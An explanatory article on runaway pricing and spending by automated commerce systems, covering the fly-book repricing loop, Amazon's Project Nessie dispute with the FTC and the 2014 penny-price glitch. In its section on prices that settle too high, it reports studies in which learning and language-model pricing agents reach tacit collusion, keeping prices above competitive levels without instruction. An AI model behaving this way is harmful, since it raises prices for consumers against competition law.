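# Runaway Spending and Pricing in Automated Marketing and Commerce

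## How software came to set prices and spend budgets

Companies use software to set prices, bid for advertising space and, most recently, buy goods on a customer's behalf. The programs run day and night without a person approving each decision. They usually run without incident, but occasionally a program does something its owner never wanted and keeps doing it. In 2011, two booksellers' programs drove the price of a biology book to $23.7 million, and in April 2023, Meta's advertising system overspent its customers' budgets.

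### The four kinds of system

The simplest kind is the repricer, software that changes a seller's prices automatically, usually in response to competitors' prices. On a marketplace such as Amazon, many sellers offer the same product, and the product page displays one offer most prominently. Amazon calls this the Featured Offer, and most sellers call it the Buy Box. Sellers who want that position have to track competitors' prices, which Amazon's free tool, *Automate pricing*, does for them. The seller picks a rule, such as staying just below the lowest competing price, and sets a minimum price (the floor) and, optionally, a maximum (the ceiling). The tool then adjusts the price as the market changes, usually within 15 minutes.

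Most repricers are simple programs. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) describe them as sets of fixed if-then rules, with one rule for when the seller holds the Buy Box and another for when a competitor does. They cite a 2017 European Commission inquiry in which most online firms tracked competitors' prices, and two-thirds of the firms that did so used pricing software. Systems that learn their own strategy are still much rarer in online retail.

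Dynamic pricing means changing a price often and automatically as demand, supply or competitors' prices change. Shoppers don't always notice it. CBS News' *Why does the price in your online shopping cart fluctuate?* followed carts at three large retailers in 2026 and found that prices moved significantly over a few weeks. The best-known form of dynamic pricing responds to demand, as Uber's surge pricing does. Surge pricing starts automatically when the riders in an area outnumber the available drivers. The higher fare draws drivers in and persuades some riders to wait. Uber calculates surges for small areas, so a crowd outside a stadium need not raise fares across town.

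Unlike the first two kinds, automated bidding spends money rather than bringing it in. When someone runs a web search, the advertising platform holds an auction among advertisers for the space beside the results. Advertisers used to enter their own bids, one for each group of keywords. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) explains that advertisers now state a goal and some limits, and software calculates a bid for every auction. A plumber might ask for as many bookings as possible at an average of $40 each, spending at most $200 a day. Advertisers call the booking a conversion, the action they pay to obtain. Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists some of the information used to set each bid: the person's device, city, browser and local time, the exact words of the search, and earlier visits to the advertiser's site. By 2021, more than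 80% of Google's advertisers used automated bidding, according to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*.

The arithmetic can be quite plain. In one of the simplest versions that Aggarwal and colleagues set out, the bid is

b = v / (1 + α)

where v is the predicted value of showing the advertisement and α is a brake. The brake starts at zero. It rises when recent auctions have cost more than an even share of the budget, and falls again when they have cost less. If a showing is worth $2 to the plumber, the software bids $2 with the brake off and $1 once α has reached 1.

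The newest kind is the AI agent, a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, which here include payments. A customer of Amazon in the United States can tell its shopping assistant, "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off." The assistant checks the price regularly and, when the discount is available, orders the headphones with the customer's default payment method. For some products, it can also complete a purchase at another company's shop. The headphone request leaves the agent little to decide, but a customer can also ask for everything the household once used to make a pumpkin pie, and the agent then has to work out which items to include.

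Adoption figures are still weak evidence of how many people let software pay for them. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), citing an Amazon vice president, reports that more than 300 million customers used the assistant's predecessor in 2025, but that figure includes everyone who used it for any purpose. OpenAI pulled back from purchases inside ChatGPT for a time, removing its Instant Checkout function in March 2026, as Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* notes.

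### One cycle, and where it breaks

These systems differ, but they all repeat the same cycle. They read data, apply a rule or a model, act, and settle payments. Each cycle starts from the results of the previous one.

| System | Reads | Decides by | Acts by | Settles when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repricer | competitors' prices, sometimes its own sales | an if-then rule | posting a new price | a customer pays that price |
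| Demand-based dynamic pricing | waiting riders, free drivers, forecasts | a formula that ties the fare to the shortage | quoting a fare | the rider pays |
| Automated bidding | facts about the viewer, past conversions, money spent so far | a prediction of value, adjusted to target and budget | bidding | the platform charges the advertiser |
| AI agent | a person's request, product pages, prices | a language model's choice of the next step | placing an order | the shop charges the saved card |

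Reading can fail because the data are wrong, old or missing. Google's Smart Bidding needs conversion tracking, which records which clicks led to a sale. Suppose a fault in the tracking code counts each of the plumber's bookings twice. The system can then pay $80 for every real booking while its figures show the $40 the plumber asked for. The target doesn't prevent this, because the software checks it against the same false count. The daily budget still limits the loss, since it depends on money spent, not bookings.

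A rule can make sense in every case its author considered and give an absurd result in the next one. In the dashboard that Hillenbrand and colleagues modelled on commercial repricers, the seller must choose whether the program goes to the maximum price, goes to the minimum, or leaves the price unchanged when the calculated price falls outside the permitted range. If the seller chooses the minimum for prices above the range, the program will charge the lowest permitted price when the formula calls for the highest. Two rules that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together when one program uses another's output as its data.

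Software can change prices so quickly that it repeats a mistake across a whole catalogue before anyone has looked at the first instance. Amazon gives sellers a daily allotment of price updates, but changes made through its own pricing tool do not count towards it.

Settlement comes last, and in advertising the system receives the final price only after the auction has closed. But a system can still catch an error at this step. In one Google checkout, an agent completes a purchase for the customer only if the final total is no higher than the one the customer confirmed.

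### What counts as a runaway incident

The ordinary cycle includes some correction. For example, the brake in the bidding formula lowers the next bids after a stretch of spending too fast. A runaway incident begins when such corrections fail. It is spending or pricing far outside what the owner intended, and it continues until something outside the system's normal logic stops it. The owner is the person or business whose money or prices are at stake. The outside stop may be a person pausing the campaign, a bank declining the card, or the warehouse running out of stock.

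Fraud differs from a runaway incident in that somebody sets out to take money by deception, and the software that pays may be working exactly as its owner configured it. Customers who rush to buy a television that a faulty program has priced at $10 are taking advantage of an error they did not cause, so the case is still a runaway incident.

The definition also excludes high prices that the seller meant to charge. *Walmart defends pricing practices, again* (James, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Walmart accused the head of Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, of misrepresenting the company's pricing practices and use of technology. That dispute is about what Walmart deliberately does or plans to do. In an experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, people designed pricing rules on a dashboard, and the rules then competed. Market prices rose under most of the added features the researchers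 tried, including warnings about price wars and advice from a language model. Those increases are a serious problem for competition law, but they fall outside the definition because every program followed its owner's rule.

It is harder to tell intended prices from unintended ones in an emergency. When fares multiply as people flee a disaster, the surge formula is working as designed. Yet Uber's staff override the formula by capping surge pricing in an area during major emergencies that affect public safety. Whether such a fare was intended depends on whether "intended" refers to the formula's design or to its use in that emergency.

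### What an incident costs

A short formula covers the money:

loss = (loss per hour × time to stop) − what is recovered

Time to stop is the time from the start of a failure until the system no longer spends or sells. The idea comes from people who run large computer services. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), a Google Cloud guide to risk analysis, divides an outage into the time until a person learns of the problem and the time from then until users are no longer affected. The first part includes delays in the data. If a log takes five minutes to arrive, every alert that depends on it comes five minutes late. Automation shortens the second part but never removes it, because even an automatic fix takes time to work.

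In a hypothetical case, a shop's advertising campaign goes wrong at 10 p.m. and starts wasting $600 an hour. The owner notices at 7:30 the next morning and has the campaign off by 8:00, after it has wasted $6,000 over ten hours. The platform refunds $1,000, so the shop loses $5,000. Halving either the hourly waste to $300 or the duration to five hours would have reduced the total waste to $3,000 and the loss, after the same refund, to $2,000.

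In the example, nine and a half of the ten hours passed before anyone noticed the problem. Responding twice as fast after that would have saved the owner a quarter of an hour and $150. But an alarm at midnight, with the same half hour to respond, would have cut the waste from $6,000 to $1,500.

Halving the hourly loss and halving its duration save the same amount only if the hourly loss stays constant, and in real failures it often doesn't. If an error costs $100 in its first hour and doubles every hour after that, ten hours cost $102,300. Halving the rate throughout reduces the total to $51,150, while halving the time reduces it to $3,100. But halving the time saves less when the damage comes early. If bargain hunters buy the whole stock of a mispriced item in the first hour, correcting the price after five hours instead of ten saves nothing.

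Some costs are hard to fit into the formula. When a price is far too high, for example, the seller usually loses sales, and lost sales are hard to count.

### How good the evidence is

The public record of these incidents is poor. Few have a post-mortem, in which the operator explains what failed, when, and how it ended. Many are known only because a seller or advertiser complained or a journalist looked into them. An advertiser can see the charge but not the fault in the platform's code, and the platform, which can see both, has little reason to publish them.

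Public databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap. The two best-known are the AI Incident Database, whose contributors mostly submit news articles, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, which uses language models to sort news reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats their totals as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such collections reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents happen, and that the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on media reports in English. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the entries also lack activity logs, descriptions of the system and information about the tools it used, which an investigator would need to tell whether a bad rule or bad data was to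 blame. The databases may also leave out simple if-then repricers, which may not count as AI.

Companies seldom disclose AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compares 9,001 AI incidents from public databases with what the companies involved had told American investors. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents for which filings were available from both before and after the event. Securities filings cover what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a few thousand dollars lost by one shopkeeper would not qualify. Still, companies are probably under more pressure to disclose incidents in these filings than anywhere else.

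No one can say how common runaway incidents are, and most of the reported sums are one party's claim. The evidence on how they happen is better, especially for pricing, because anyone can copy prices from a public web page and work out the rule behind them. Only the advertiser and the platform can see an advertising bill.

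## Repricing programs that drive each other's prices up or down

In April 2011, Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out two booksellers' pricing rules by watching prices on a public Amazon page. A researcher in his lab had gone there to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Fifteen sellers offered used copies, starting at $35.54. Two others offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

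### The fly book

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen recalls that he first suspected a joke, but the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were established businesses with thousands of recent customer ratings. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million. By the end of that day, the more expensive copy cost $3,536,675.57.

Eisen kept watching the prices and found a pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The pattern held without deviation for another week. He concluded that both sellers used pricing programs and that neither program checked whether its result made sense.

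Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival, since multiplying by 0.9983 turns $10.00 into $9.98. Bordeebook's rule is odder, because a seller who always charges more than its only rival should expect few sales. Perhaps some buyers would pay extra for its much longer record of good feedback, but Eisen preferred the explanation that bordeebook didn't have the book. In his view, it listed a copy hoping its reputation would bring in an order, which it would then have to fill by buying the book elsewhere. A price 27% above profnath's would cover the purchase and leave a margin. Eisen inferred both motives from the prices alone, but either rule would be reasonable against a competitor whose price didn't change.

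The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) credits profnath with the correction, while UPI (2011) reports that Eisen thought an Amazon worker had probably corrected the prices by hand. Bordeebook's new price was again 1.27059 times profnath's, so its program was apparently still running the rule that had helped drive the prices up. Whoever stepped in may therefore have changed only profnath's price.

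### The loop factor

The loop factor is the number that multiplies a price in one full round of sellers reacting to each other. For the fly book it was

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

so each round added almost 27%. Profnath's tiny discount barely slowed the climb. If a price starts at P, then after n rounds it is

P × 1.2684ⁿ

When the lab first saw the page, bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Two rounds of repricing raise that price to within a dollar of what Eisen saw at the end of the second day, and ten raise it to its peak of about $23.7 million.

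Nobody recorded how the climb began. If it started from $134.97, the price after the reset, it took about 51 rounds, or roughly seven weeks at one round a day. After 10 rounds the price would have been $1,455, which is high for a book but not obviously a malfunction. It would have reached about $15,700 after 20 rounds, $169,000 after 30, and $1.8 million after 40. On that assumption, the loop had been running for nearly six weeks before anyone in Eisen's lab looked.

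The climb was slow only because profnath's price changed once a day. Amazon's own repricing tool usually reacts within 15 minutes. If both programs reacted that quickly, each round would take up to half an hour, and all 51 rounds would be over in little more than a day.

A price ceiling of $500 on bordeebook's side would have been enough to contain the climb. Starting from $134.97, the rule would have raised its price to $562 in the sixth round, so bordeebook would have stopped at $500 and profnath would have settled at $499.15. A $500 ceiling on profnath's side would also have worked, with bordeebook stopping at $635. In a loop of two sellers, one limit bounds both prices, though $500 is still far too much for a book that costs $35.54 used. If the seller had set the program to drop to its minimum price on reaching the ceiling, the climb would have started again from there.

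### Falling prices, fixed steps and more sellers

If the loop factor is below 1, the price falls each round. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, the loop factor is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and the price halves in 35 rounds. At half an hour a round, that takes less than 18 hours. Each cut is a percentage of the current price, so the price never reaches zero, but it can fall well below the cost of the goods. A price floor stops the fall if the seller has set it correctly, but some sellers have not done so.

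Many rules subtract a fixed amount from a competitor's price instead of multiplying it. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that sellers' software could keep a price, for example, $1 below the competition. Two sellers with that rule take $2 off the price in every round, however low it already is. A $20 item reaches $12 in four rounds and zero in ten. If they undercut by a penny each, the fall from $20 to $12 takes 400 rounds, or more than eight days at half an hour a round, so someone has a fair chance of noticing. The loop factor is exactly 1 in both cases, because the programs lower the price only by subtraction.

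Combining a percentage rule with a fixed-dollar rule can produce prices that settle down. Suppose one seller charges 10% less than its competitor, and the competitor charges $5 more than the first seller. Each round changes the competitor's price from P to 0.9P + 5, which settles at $50, with the first seller at $45, whatever the starting prices were. With other combinations, the result depends on the starting price. If one seller charges $5 less than its competitor and the competitor charges 27% more than the first seller, P becomes 1.27 × (P − 5). A price of about $23.52 stays the same, but any higher price keeps rising and any lower one keeps falling. The same two programs would therefore keep raising the price of a book that the competitor first listed at $30 and keep lowering the price of one it listed at $20. A seller who tested the rules on a few products could easily miss one of these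 failures.

Eisen expected even stranger behaviour with more than two sellers. If three programs follow each other in a ring, the loop factor includes all three multipliers, and the pricing rule becomes harder for an outsider to work out. But many repricers follow the lowest competing price, and an extra seller can then stabilise prices. If a third bookseller had offered a new copy of the fly book at a fixed $150, and profnath's program had tracked the cheapest new copy, profnath's price could not have risen above $149.75 and bordeebook's would have stopped at about $190.

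The third bookseller would not stop a downward spiral, because two programs undercutting each other would soon cut their prices below $150 and continue from there. A third program that joined in would make prices fall faster. When programs follow the lowest price, prices in a crowded market therefore spiral down more easily than up.

### Price matching and Project Nessie

A retailer can also match its competitors' prices instead of undercutting them. Two programs that copy each other exactly have a loop factor of 1 and no fixed step, so they stay at whatever price they have reached. This can turn a temporary discount into a lasting one. Tech Oversight (2023), an advocacy group, cites a Wall Street Journal report in which former Amazon employees said this happened after sales at Target, a large American retailer. Amazon and other shops would match Target's sale price. When Target ended the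 sale, the others could stay at the low price because they were still matching each other.

Amazon spokesperson Tim Doyle told GeekWire that the company built a program called Project Nessie to stop price matching from producing unusual outcomes "where prices became so low that they were unsustainable". He said the program ran for a few years on a subset of products, didn't work as intended, and was scrapped.

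The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, gives almost the opposite account. Its *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Nessie existed solely to raise prices. In early tests, Amazon had found that competitors' programs often matched its increases. Nessie then predicted, for each product, how likely the cheapest competing shop was to match an increase. Amazon raised its price where a match was likely, and kept the higher price if the other shop followed.

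Competitors often took a while to respond, so Amazon was temporarily more expensive. According to the FTC, Amazon accepted that risk if the others followed at least 20% of the time. If 20% was the break-even point, the gain from one successful increase covered the losses from four failures. The complaint cites Amazon's own calculations that Nessie brought in more than $1 billion of additional profit from 2016 through 2018. It also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during the holiday season and its Prime Day sale, when more customers and journalists were watching, and paused it in 2019 because of regulatory scrutiny.

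The two accounts differ less on the mechanics than they first appear to. When several programs are stuck at a low price because they match each other, one retailer has to raise its price first and see whether the rest follow. A tool built to do this would do much of what the FTC describes. The disagreement is about the starting prices, which Amazon says were unsustainably low and the FTC says were already profitable for Amazon. Amazon's margins on the products before each increase would largely settle this. The reported profits make it hard to believe that the tool didn't work, but they come from one side's filing.

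The court has not yet decided who is right. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024) let the federal claims proceed, including a separate count about Nessie that Amazon had argued was filed too late and contradicted precedent. The judge had to assume at that stage that the alleged facts were true, so the order is not evidence for the FTC's version. In March 2025, Law360 reported that the same court had ended New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's state-law claims over Nessie because it found nothing "unconscionable" in a program that matches competitors' price increases.

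The remaining case is due to go to trial in Seattle on March 29, 2027, without a jury. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides answered each other's last major pretrial motions on November 25, 2026, and that their replies are due on December 23. The trial date may still change because Amazon faces several trials in 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute between Amazon and the FTC over whether a delay in California should postpone the others.

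### Prices that settle too high

Price matching can keep prices high as well as low. The FTC says that Jeff Wilke, who once ran Amazon's consumer business, wanted its main pricing algorithm never to change a price first and to match every change by a competitor to the penny. A shop that cut its price would then win few customers from Amazon and earn less on each sale, so it would have little reason to cut again. According to the FTC, Wilke predicted that prices would rise. Amazon says the FTC "has it backwards" because matching low prices gives customers low prices.

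A high price can sustain itself, as a small example shows. Two shops sell an item that costs them $10. Customers buy 20 a day in total from whichever shop is cheaper, and split evenly when the prices are equal. At $20, each shop sells ten and makes $100 a day. If one cuts its price to $19 and the other takes a day to react, the first shop sells all 20 and makes $180, a gain of $80. Suppose both shops then drop to $14 and stay there. Each now makes $40 a day, $60 less than before. After two days at $14, the shop that made the cut has lost $120, more than the $80 it gained. It therefore does better to keep its price at $20 unless it puts very little weight on future profit.

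Faster software strengthens this effect. If the other shop's program reacts in 15 minutes instead of a day, the gain from the cut shrinks from $80 to less than $1, assuming steady sales. More competitors weaken the effect because each shop earns less at the high price. With five shops, each makes only $40 a day at the $20 price, so a shop that captures the whole market for a day by cutting its price gains $140. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of markets with different language models, also describes high prices as harder to sustain with more firms.

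Economists call this outcome tacit collusion, meaning that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Programs can reach it without anyone writing a rule for it. One method, Q-learning, tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price in simulated repeated markets. Fish and colleagues then examined whether language-model agents selling in repeated markets would also raise prices above that level without being told to collude.

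Simulations with identical agents may exaggerate the danger, because real firms use different models, instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines differences in how much weight agents give to future profit and how much of their competitors' price history they can see. In the study's model, unequal patience makes high prices harder to sustain, since the less patient agent has more to gain from a cut. As a rough illustration, a shop in the two-shop example will leave its price at $20 only if it values a dollar tomorrow at 57 cents or more today. If either shop falls below that threshold, it cuts its price and the arrangement breaks down, however patient the other is.

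A fixed price limit catches spirals like the fly book's because a loop factor above 1 eventually pushes the price past any limit. But it may never catch a high price that stays stable. According to the FTC, customers bought more than 8 million items at Nessie's prices in April 2018 and paid almost $194 million for them, or about $24 each, which doesn't look like an error.

Narrower limits help with some products. The Markup found that the price of black beans on Amazon once jumped from $3.17 to $24.50 during the pandemic. A $500 ceiling would not have caught that, but a ceiling at three times the usual price would have. But a price that settles 20% or 40% too high is within the range of ordinary changes in cost and demand, and a check based on past prices will stop flagging it once it has lasted long enough. In the two-shop example, an $18 ceiling would block the $20 price, but neither shop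 has a reason to set one, because its customers pay the higher price and the shop earns more.

### Evidence from real markets

*Who Leads and Who Collects* cites evidence from 2016 that repricers were widespread on Amazon. For that evidence, researchers recorded the offers of the top 20 sellers of each of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes for four months, and looked for sellers whose price changes seemed automatic. Best-selling products tend to attract many sellers, so the results are weaker evidence about obscure items like the fly book.

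More recent research examines how the programs affect prices. The clearest comparison in *Who Leads and Who Collects* is from German petrol stations. In local markets with two competing firms, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. A general rise in costs or demand would not easily explain that difference. However, Brown and MacKay found in 2023 that prices can rise for all sellers even when only some have faster pricing technology, so the two findings conflict on whether one fast seller is enough. Musolff reported in 2022 that repricers' movements on Amazon were consistent with tacit collusion. This is weaker evidence than the German comparison because the pattern may have another cause.

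## Wrong data and failed price floors

A pricing program that receives or sends a wrong number can fail badly even without a competitor's program to react to. This happened to sellers on Amazon's UK site on the evening of Friday, December 12, 2014, when many of their goods went on sale for 1p.

### The penny prices of December 2014

The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a repricer made by a small company in Derry, Northern Ireland. The Irish Times' *Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut* gives its speed as 60,000 listings an hour. The company advertised the service as "risk free and safe in every way", according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Between 7 and 8 p.m., the software sent Amazon wrong prices, and Amazon displayed them. Shoppers bought in bulk. One ordered 59 mobile phones from a Scottish electronics retailer at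 a penny each, Digital Trends reported.

The company stopped sending wrong prices after about an hour, but those already on Amazon stayed there until somebody replaced them. At 9:33 p.m., it told customers by email that it was still looking for the cause. At 11:08 p.m., it was restoring the prices that sellers had originally imported, and early on Saturday it said that work was largely complete. The restoration reached only accounts that still had updates enabled, so a seller who had switched the repricer off would have had to correct the prices another way.

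RepricerExpress was supposed never to price an item below the seller's minimum, but Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* says it somehow ignored this safeguard. The company gave no cause in its statements over the following days. A self-reinforcing loop, which Fortune blamed, is a poor explanation. If a program cut the price of a £20 item by 5% every minute, the item would still cost 92p after an hour, and a working floor would have stopped the fall long before that. A blank or zero minimum price would explain both the missing floor and the identical prices on unrelated goods, though this is a guess.

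The floor was part of the same program that produced the wrong prices, so it failed too. Amazon had a separate check for suspicious prices, but sellers could switch it off, and those who had done so before December 12 had no floor left once the repricer's failed. In a statement published by ChannelX (2014), Brendan Doherty, the chief executive of RepricerExpress, urged sellers to leave the check on. The week before, Amazon had told UK sellers that it would end the blanket opt-out on January 14, 2015, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*. After that date, sellers would have to give Amazon a minimum and a maximum price for each product or accept its default rules.

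### What sellers lost

Go2Games, a video games retailer, published the most exact figures. Amazon shipped 220 of the company's orders over the weekend. Customers had paid £146.59 for those goods, which were worth £10,990.78. The staff were at their Christmas party when the prices fell and didn't notice straight away. If every order had gone out, the company would have lost more than £350,000 and taken in £262, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company*.

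Other sellers gave rougher estimates. In London Loves Business' *Nightmare before Christmas for Amazon sellers* (2014), Judith Blackford, who ran the fancy dress business Kiddymania, put her loss at about £20,000. Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour and guessed that he had lost £50,000 to £100,000 of stock. MCV, apparently describing the same business, reported that Amazon had already marked £30,000 of the stock as dispatched. Another seller told customers that it had lost over 10,000 units, worth £100,000, for less than £100. Those numbers are at least consistent with each other, since 10,000 items at 1p bring in £100.

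Many of these sums probably value the stock at its normal selling price, which overstates the cost of replacing it. Some also include orders that Amazon later cancelled. But they leave out the sales that shops missed in the two weeks before Christmas because they had run out of stock.

The estimate of the total is much weaker. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* took its headline figure from Feedvisor, which sold a competing repricer, and put the number of affected sellers at around 2,000. Those figures imply 37,500 items per seller, a lot for businesses that often operated from a garage or spare bedroom. Feedvisor's blog post, *Nightmare Amazon-Repricing-Glitch Before Christmas* (Ben-David, 2014), mentioned only hundreds of sellers. The 75 million would also be items listed at the wrong price, and customers ordered only a fraction of them.

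### Dispatch made the loss final

Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders. Whether a particular seller escaped depended largely on who packed the goods.

Sellers who dispatch their own orders have time to check them first. One such seller, commenting on ChannelX's report, had noticed a single sale at the wrong price and quickly set the stock of the affected items to zero. Its packers also checked the price on every order, so a 1p sale would not have shipped. However, customers angry about cancelled orders left one-star reviews, which caused some sellers to lose the Buy Box.

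Many others used Fulfilment by Amazon (FBA), in which Amazon stores a seller's goods and ships them automatically when someone orders. The seller may not see an order until the parcel has gone. Amazon could cancel an order only before it shipped, and Practical Ecommerce heard that priority and two-day orders had gone out anyway. Lora Von Bury, a seller, phoned Amazon within an hour. Fifty hours later, she reached an employee who stopped two of her 30 remaining orders. The sales had ended on Friday night. On Monday afternoon, nearly 72 hours after the wrong prices appeared, sellers were still reporting new shipments, according to a Guardian article that Manchester Digital reprinted as *Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch*.

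Automatic dispatch has the same effect when a person makes the mistake. In *Bots Exploit 1-Minute Pricing Error*, Seller_m5CFZOyYOWL8C describes listing a £599 product at £10 for a minute to see how Amazon's fees would change. Customers bought 30 units. An account manager promised to cancel the orders, but 18 shipped. Other sellers replied that Amazon can take 15 minutes or more than an hour to process a change, so the £10 price had probably lasted longer than a minute.

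In July 2026, shoppers at H-E-B, a Texas supermarket chain, found that some online orders went through without payment. IBTimes UK's *H-E-B Free Grocery Glitch Sparks Chaos After Shoppers Cash In* (2026) reports that the chain suspended online ordering and that employees put groceries from cancelled orders back on the shelves. Online grocery orders often stay in the shop until a customer collects them, which leaves more time to cancel. A price floor would not have helped, because the fault was in payment and nothing in the report suggests that the prices were wrong.

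### A shipping charge that nobody paid

In a later incident, Amazon's data feed, which supplies repricers with the cost of each offer, mistakenly added a shipping charge of £4.49 or £2.99 to FBA goods that had none. Repricers then cut the price of the goods by the same amount.

This most likely happened in 2024. The sellers' posts about it are undated, but one of the threads was online by April 2025. The discussion of the £599 product appears to be from 2025, and in it a seller recalled that Amazon's repricing "went a bit crazy last year and dropped a lot of prices". The seller may have been referring to something else.

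Repricers subtract shipping for a good reason. Amazon's *AnyOfferChangedNotification*, a page for software developers, explains that the feed ranks offers by landed price, which is the price plus shipping, minus any loyalty points. A repricer therefore chooses a total and works backwards:

item price = target total − shipping charge

For FBA goods, the shipping charge should be zero. In a reply to Seller_WBZqB97UO8Unv's *Fba items having postage charges added to price*, a user of the repricer BQool reported selling £6 items for 67p. The program presumably subtracted the false £4.49 shipping charge from a target total of £5.16, and customers paid only the remaining 67p. With the correct charge, it would have set the price at £5.16. The false charge explains only £4.49 of the £5.33 drop. The other 84p may have come from ordinary competition, or the seller may have rounded the original price.

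The seller made more than 300 sales and expected to lose £2 to £3 on each after fees, or at least £600 to £900 in total. The fault took a fixed £4.49 off each price, so cheaper items had larger percentage discounts. The discount on a £50 item would be 9%. Seller_0KUBbLWjYxgEf's *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper*, the main thread on the fault, first reports products selling for 70% to 90% less than usual, which matches a £4.49 reduction on items priced between about £5 and £6.40.

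A price floor should have prevented this, and one seller's remedy suggests why it didn't. The seller, who used a repricer called Informed, added £4.49 to every minimum price, which stopped the losses but left many products far too expensive. That would explain the failure if the program compared the minimum with the total, including the false £4.49 charge. An item sold for 67p would then total £5.16 and pass a £5 minimum. Raising the minimum to £9.49 would keep the price of such an item at £5 or more, but an item without the false charge would cost at least £9.49.

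The fault also affected sellers who had no repricer. In *Possible Pricing Error*, Seller_12pMeBWoPHK1S reported that a £9.99 product had dropped to £1.26 and traced the fault to Amazon's own button for matching the Featured Offer. Subtracting £4.49 once would have left £5.50. A competitor's program may have already cut its price by £4.49, from £10.24 to £5.75, and the button may then have matched that wrong price and subtracted £4.49 again.

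All this evidence comes from anonymous posts on Amazon's seller forums, so the losses are impossible to check. The mechanism is more credible, because users of BQool, Informed and Repricer.com (formerly RepricerExpress) described similar cuts. An even clearer example comes from Seller_CbzxItCXdYU8k, who reports in *Added shipping fee on items sold outside of the UK* that a false charge of 3.99 made a repricing app set a price of 21, exactly 3.99 below the 24.99 offer it was responding to.

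In a comment on ChannelX's *Amazon shipping charges glitch displays wrong carriage cost* (2019), a reader complained that Amazon's feeds had already been causing a repricer to take £5.99 off random items for weeks, for about 20 minutes at a time.

It can be hard to tell a false charge from a real one. Informed Repricer's *Incident involving incorrect shipping prices* (2017) describes how, in September 2017, the company's customers reported unusually high and low prices, and its engineers found strange shipping charges in Amazon's feed. The engineers halted repricing for the affected users almost six hours after the first complaint, then found the same charges live on Amazon's site and in customers' orders. Informed had been right to subtract the charges, since the totals came out correctly, and it resumed repricing about two hours later. The company concluded that it couldn't prevent such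 incidents, but it planned alerts for abnormal changes. Sellers can't set a shipping charge on FBA goods, so a repricer might have avoided the problem for those goods by holding back any price change that depended on one.

### A floor that held

Informed had a different failure in April 2018, but this time the price floor worked. A minor software change left the seller's identification number blank when the program checked who held the Buy Box. A seller who already held it therefore appeared not to, and the program kept lowering the price to win it until the price reached the seller's minimum.

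Informed Repricer's *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018) reports that the errors affected about 200 users. The company released the change on April 3, received the first complaint on April 5, and issued two patches that day that didn't solve the problem. It found the cause on April 9, and all prices were correct again by the evening of April 10. The failure lasted about a week, compared with about an hour for the worst of the RepricerExpress incident, but no seller should have had to sell below a price it had chosen in advance.

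Informed checked the minimum price as the last step before sending a price to Amazon. An earlier mistake could still produce a bad price, but the program would not send one below the floor. The company later added a check at the same step that compared Amazon's data with its own records, which could catch a blank seller number directly.

A floor can also go out of date. Repricer (2026), formerly RepricerExpress, warns sellers that Amazon raised its FBA fees on January 15, 2026, by an average of 8 cents a unit and by 25 cents for small items priced between $10 and $50. A seller whose minimum price left a profit of 20 cents on such an item would now lose 5 cents on every sale at that price. The program would still be keeping prices at or above the floor, and the seller might notice only a healthy number of sales.

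### Cameras for $94.48 and a discount of 100%

Large companies also misprice their own goods. During its Prime Day sale in July 2019, Amazon sold professional cameras and lenses for $94.48 each, including a lens that normally cost about $13,000. Android Authority (2019) said this was probably a mistake because products with very different values had the same price. Amazon was the seller, so no outside repricer caused the low prices.

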